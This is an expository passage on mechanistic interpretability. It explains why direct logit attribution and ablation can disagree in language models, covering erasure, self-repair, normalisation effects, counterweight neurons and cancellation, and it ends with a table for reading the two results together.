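In a toy model of the two responses, one component contributes $x$ to a logit and a later one contributes $f$, so the output is $x + f$. Under erasure, $f = -x$, so the output is zero with or without the first component. Under self-repair in the strict sense, $f$ is zero while the first component works and equals the first component's usual contribution when it doesn't. Ablating the first component changes nothing in either case, even though it had a net effect under strict self-repair. In a normal run, the later component's attribution is negative under erasure and zero under strict self-repair.

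Erasure also makes late MLP layers harder to interpret. A layer that lowers the logit of "Warsaw" does not necessarily store anything about Poland, because it may lower whichever token has the highest logit. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn that some MLP neurons may have no clear meaning in terms of the prompt.

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small has backup heads, which compensate when other heads are ablated. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model also compensates for ablation and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary.

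### Normalisation and anti-erasure neurons

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on general text, using a million tokens for Pythia 1B and several other models. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. For many heads in the later layers, ablation again had less effect than attribution suggested. The compensation was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. For some tokens, ablating a head that favoured the right answer raised that answer's logit.

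Part of the compensation requires no response from any later component. Removing a head's output usually makes the final residual stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else in the stream counts for more. If $S$ is the normalisation scale before the ablation and $S'$ the scale after it, then with no later heads or MLP layers to respond,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

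Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 to the logit, and removing the head's contribution subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution because it applies to the whole logit.

Rushing and Nanda ablated one last-layer head of Pythia 160M and looked at the tokens for which the head mattered most. The scale shrank for 91% of these tokens when they resampled the head's output, 99% when they replaced it with its mean and 100% when they set it to zero. Across many layers, rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough indication, partly because they had to clip each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to get a usable average.

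Much of the rest comes from what they call anti-erasure neurons, which behave like the later neuron in the Warsaw example. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia 160M, took the tokens for which that layer compensated most, and looked at the neuron that compensated most on each. That neuron usually lowered the right token's logit in the normal run and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole almost always raised the right token's logit, so its total attribution would have hidden these neurons. In one layer of Llama 7B, the top neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

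Looking only at the neuron that changed most makes the mechanism seem simpler than it is, because that neuron was selected for its large change. Rushing and Nanda estimated that around 40% of the neurons in the last layer also changed slightly, in ways that largely cancelled out. The top neurons also differed between prompts, and none was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation. One can't correct an ablation result by a fixed factor, but freezing the normalisation scale and avoiding zero ablation remove one source of the discrepancy.

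### Opposition that exists before the ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that one explanation is enough. They propose that the components that seem to repair the damage already oppose the ablated component in the normal run, and that ablation only removes what they oppose. A single ablation can't test this because it gives only one measurement besides the normal run, so they removed the signal gradually.

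The task is to judge whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. The models are instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons, which the paper calls the core, account for 53–57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

If a core neuron has activation $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, they set the activation to

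$$\frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron is in its normal state, at $\lambda = 0$ it favours neither verdict, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has its partner's activation. Every ordinary ablation corresponds to some value of $\lambda$. If the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, zeroing the neuron corresponds to $\lambda = -2$, which more than reverses its signal. For a pair with activations of 3 and −3, zeroing corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, which removes the signal exactly. The same ablation therefore has different effects on the signal in different prompts, which could explain some of the noise in earlier studies.

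For each value of $\lambda$, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much various later directions contribute to the right verdict. These directions are MLP neurons or comparable parts of attention heads and weight matrices. To measure a contribution, the researchers swapped the direction's activation for its value on the partner statement and recorded the change in the verdict. They claim that the contribution follows a straight line,

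$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

A direction with a negative $\gamma$ works against the core and is called a counterweight, while one with a positive $\gamma$ passes the core's signal on and is called a relay. In the Warsaw example, $\lambda = 0$ corresponds to zeroing neuron 1. The later neuron's own contribution is −0.2 and its $\gamma$ is −0.6, so removing half of neuron 1's signal should change the later neuron's total contribution from −0.8 to −0.5. If the later neuron responded only to a severe loss of that signal, its contribution would stay near −0.8.

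Of the 81 directions that the core can influence, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. A nonzero slope doesn't prove that the relationship is linear, but lines fitted at $\lambda$ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. This is evidence against a backup that switches on abruptly, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit too. The slopes were generally steeper for directions whose read weights were better aligned with the core's write vector, as expected if those directions respond to the core's output.

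Some counterweights support the right verdict when the core is patched. One neuron in Gemma lowered the combined margin for a true statement and its false partner by 2.1 in the normal run, but raised it by 1.1 when the core's activation was replaced with the partner's. The neuron opposes the core in both runs, but the patched core pushes towards the wrong verdict, so opposing it now supports the right one, which can look like a backup taking over.

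Normalisation can't explain such a reversal, because multiplying a negative contribution by a positive number leaves it negative. In three directions that Ahmad and colleagues checked, from Llama, Gemma and Qwen, normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the direction's contribution. The earlier figure of 30% is higher because it includes the effect of rescaling on the whole logit, which is far larger.

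The evidence comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer. The researchers also chose directions whose vocabulary projections contained words about truth or falsity, so counterweights may not outnumber relays in general. The response is linear only between the core's two natural activations and levels off beyond them. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary-and-John task followed the same relationship, all as counterweights. Neither task requires the model to produce a fact, such as a country's capital.

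If the account also holds for token mappings, ablation better estimates what a neuron contributes to an ordinary prediction. In the Warsaw example, the later neuron cancels 0.6 of neuron 1's 1.5 in every normal run, so only 0.9 reaches the output.

### An output that later heads delete

An attribution can be high even if the model deletes nearly everything the component wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model trained on web text and Python code. To track how much of a component's output $b$ is still present in a later residual stream $a$, they calculated

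$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2},$$

which is about 1 if the output is intact and 0 if it is gone. For one attention head in layer 0, the ratio stayed close to 1 until the attention in layer 2, where it fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 write in the opposite direction to the first head, and together they remove about 91% of its output.

They then subtracted the first head's output from the information that these six heads copy. The ratio stayed at 0.91, so the deletion depends on the heads reading that output. The output may still have been useful, since other components can use it before layer 2.

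Direct logit attribution treats the head's output as if it reached the end of the model intact. Across the model's top two predictions at many positions, the first head's attribution correlated at −0.70 with that of the erasing heads, which cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution. Given "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the first head's attribution favours "bottom" over "top". But when Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text, its attribution stayed the same, so the head can't be using the sentence to choose between the two words. The attributions of other high-scoring heads changed sharply under the same test.

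The attribution here is arithmetically correct, because the sum includes the erasing heads' negative terms. The error is interpreting the first head's term without them. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different right answers, because a constant push towards "bottom" would then help on some prompts and hurt on others. They also recommend using activation patching alongside attribution.

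The counterexample concerns one attention head in a small model, and the components that delete its output are also attention heads. MLP neurons may do something similar. The token detectors that Voita and colleagues found in OPT mostly suppress the token that activates them, which would cancel part of what the embedding contributes to that token's logit.

Cancellation also occurs on a much larger scale. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up the contributions for and against the predicted token in 18 models. Those against it typically totalled about seven times the net contribution, so a net of 1 would be the result of about 8 in favour and 7 against. A neuron with an attribution of 1.5 then seems to account for more than the entire prediction, but removing it along with whatever opposes it might change little.

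For this reason, Oskin counts how many components it takes to reach 90% of the net contribution, rather than 90% of the total with signs ignored. In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, 53 components are enough, while the usual count runs to thousands. Keeping just eight neurons and attention channels at the position of the prediction, and zeroing the rest there, still produced the same token. But everything at earlier positions stayed intact, so the eight don't include the components that prepared the information there. These results come from a single-author preprint.

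### Neurons that act through other positions

A component can also matter a great deal but have no direct attribution. Ablating the early layers of the Chinchilla model had large effects, but the layers had almost no direct effect because later layers use their outputs, in some cases at other positions.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, measured how common this is in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For 100 web documents, each cut to 128 tokens, they computed how much every MLP neuron at every position contributes to the logit of each actual next token. They multiplied the neuron's activation by the gradient of the logit, which includes effects that pass through later layers. More than half the time, the layer 0 neuron with the largest contribution was at an earlier position than the prediction.

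The largest contributions are more likely to come from earlier positions by chance, because a token near the end has more than a hundred positions before it and only one of its own. But that effect would be the same in every layer, and Arora and colleagues found that the largest contributions came from earlier positions more often in early layers than in late ones. Direct logit attribution would give all of the neurons at these earlier positions a score of zero.

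Most neurons' activations also depend on distant tokens. The researchers picked 128 neurons at random in each layer and traced their strongest activations back to the input. The preceding eight tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. In later layers, the tokens that trigger a mapping may therefore be far from the position where the neuron responds.

Like attribution graphs, this broader measure holds attention patterns fixed. It would therefore leave out the quote-detecting neuron's effect on where the attention head attends in Gao and colleagues' circuit.

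The study also shows that a high score on the broader measure doesn't guarantee a visible effect. Arora and colleagues selected neurons by attribution on questions about state capitals, grouped them into 64 clusters and zeroed one cluster at a time. Most ablations hardly changed the top answers, but zeroing a cluster associated with capital cities changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas". Since the model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%, the logit for "Austin" could fall considerably before the answer changed.

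### Large outputs with little effect in GPT-2 small

In the last MLP layer of a model, no later attention or MLP layer can compensate for an ablation. One might therefore expect the neurons with the largest outputs to matter most. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, found otherwise in GPT-2 small. On 11.3% of tokens, one neuron in the last MLP layer is strongly active, and four others nearly always activate with it. Balogh calls these five the core, and sorted 15 others that respond on the same tokens into two further groups:

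| Neurons | Share of output norm on these tokens | Change in perplexity when zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 that promote common words such as "the" and "and" | 54% | +0.2% |
| 10 that suppress wrong candidates | 23% | +1.3% |
| 5 that respond to paragraph and clause boundaries | 4% | −0.3% |

The norm measures the length of what the neurons write, not whether it favours the right token. Raising the logit of "the" improves the prediction when "the" comes next and worsens it otherwise. Consistent with this, zeroing the five core neurons raised perplexity by 2.4% where the next token was hard to predict and lowered it by 0.4% where it was easy. The average change is small partly because it combines these opposite effects. The norm also covers only the 11.3% of tokens, while the perplexity covers all of them. But even if the whole average increase came from that 11.3%, perplexity there would rise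 by only about 2%.

For most tokens, the layer as a whole slightly lowers the average probability of the word that actually comes next. This resembles the late MLP layers in Chinchilla, which push down the model's top-ranked token.

Balogh also applied the knowledge-neuron search to this layer, using 20 factual prompts. Zeroing the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average, with increases for 17 of the 20 prompts. Eight neurons were each in the top 20 for at least 16 prompts, so they can't be specific to one fact. Balogh interprets them as promoting common words and so suppressing an answer that attention has already supplied.

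The increase is surprising because a positive score in the original method means that zeroing the neuron alone lowers the right answer's probability. Either the ranking included neurons with negative scores, or zeroing 20 neurons at once has a different effect from zeroing each alone. The experiment is good evidence that a high score doesn't imply storage, but weaker evidence against storage in MLP layers generally, since other studies place the recall of facts in earlier layers. The study also has a single author and covers one small model, tested on Wikipedia text. Balogh has yet to test the prediction that larger models have a similar structure in their last layer.

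### Stopping a repetition loop

The component that writes a token most strongly may also be the wrong place to intervene. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma et al., 2026) studies repetition loops in Google's Gemma 4 models. When asked to list the 88 constellations, Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest model tested, got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for every remaining entry.

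They recorded a generation with such a loop, then zeroed the attention or MLP output of one layer at a time and measured how the probability of the next repeated token changed. The effect was strongest in layers 13 to 15, but editing those layers was not the best way to prevent loops. They chose an edit that reverses and slightly weakens the write vector of one neuron in layer 10 and triples the write vector of one in layer 12. On the prompts used to select it, this edit reduced loops from 13 in 128 generations to none.

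Attribution identifies which layer writes "Volans" once the loop has started, whereas ablation tests what keeps the model from entering the loop during a whole generation. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so a small change early on can lead to quite different text. Hase and colleagues had found a similar gap between where tracing locates a fact and where editing it works best.

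The edit did less well in further tests. On new prompts and random seeds, it reduced loops from 6 to 1 in 96 generations, but the share of requested items the model covered fell from 80% to 70%. When the model could reason before answering, the edit did no better than some random edits of the same size. A simpler edit to the layer 10 neuron alone had also removed every loop at first, but on new generations it reduced them only from 6 to 4.

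The location of the strongest effect also varied. In six further recordings per model, it was never in the layer that Lazaridis and colleagues had originally selected. In two of the larger models, the importance rankings of neurons were almost unrelated between recordings of the same prompt. The result for layers 13 to 15 may therefore be specific to one loop. The researchers use attribution only to suggest candidates, which they then test on complete generations.

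### Combining the two results

The table assumes that both measurements concern the same token or logit difference. "Low" means close to zero.

| Attribution | Ablation effect | What it can mean | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The component promotes the token directly, and most of its contribution survives. It may still only amplify a choice made earlier. | Patch the earlier components that feed it. |
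| High | Low | Later components cancel the contribution in normal runs, a backup replaces it, or normalisation makes up for the loss. Under mean ablation, the contribution may also be the same for every prompt, like a shared offset. | Look for later components with negative attributions, remove the signal by degrees, freeze the normalisation scale, and try another kind of ablation. |
| Low | High | The component works through later layers or from another position. Or the ablation disrupts the model in a way unrelated to the mapping. | Use path patching to find the route, and repeat the ablation with the output from a closely matched prompt. |
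| Low | Low | The component plays no part, or another component supplies the same information to later layers. Neurons with opposite effects may also cancel within a layer. | Ablate the component together with likely substitutes, and examine its neurons separately. |
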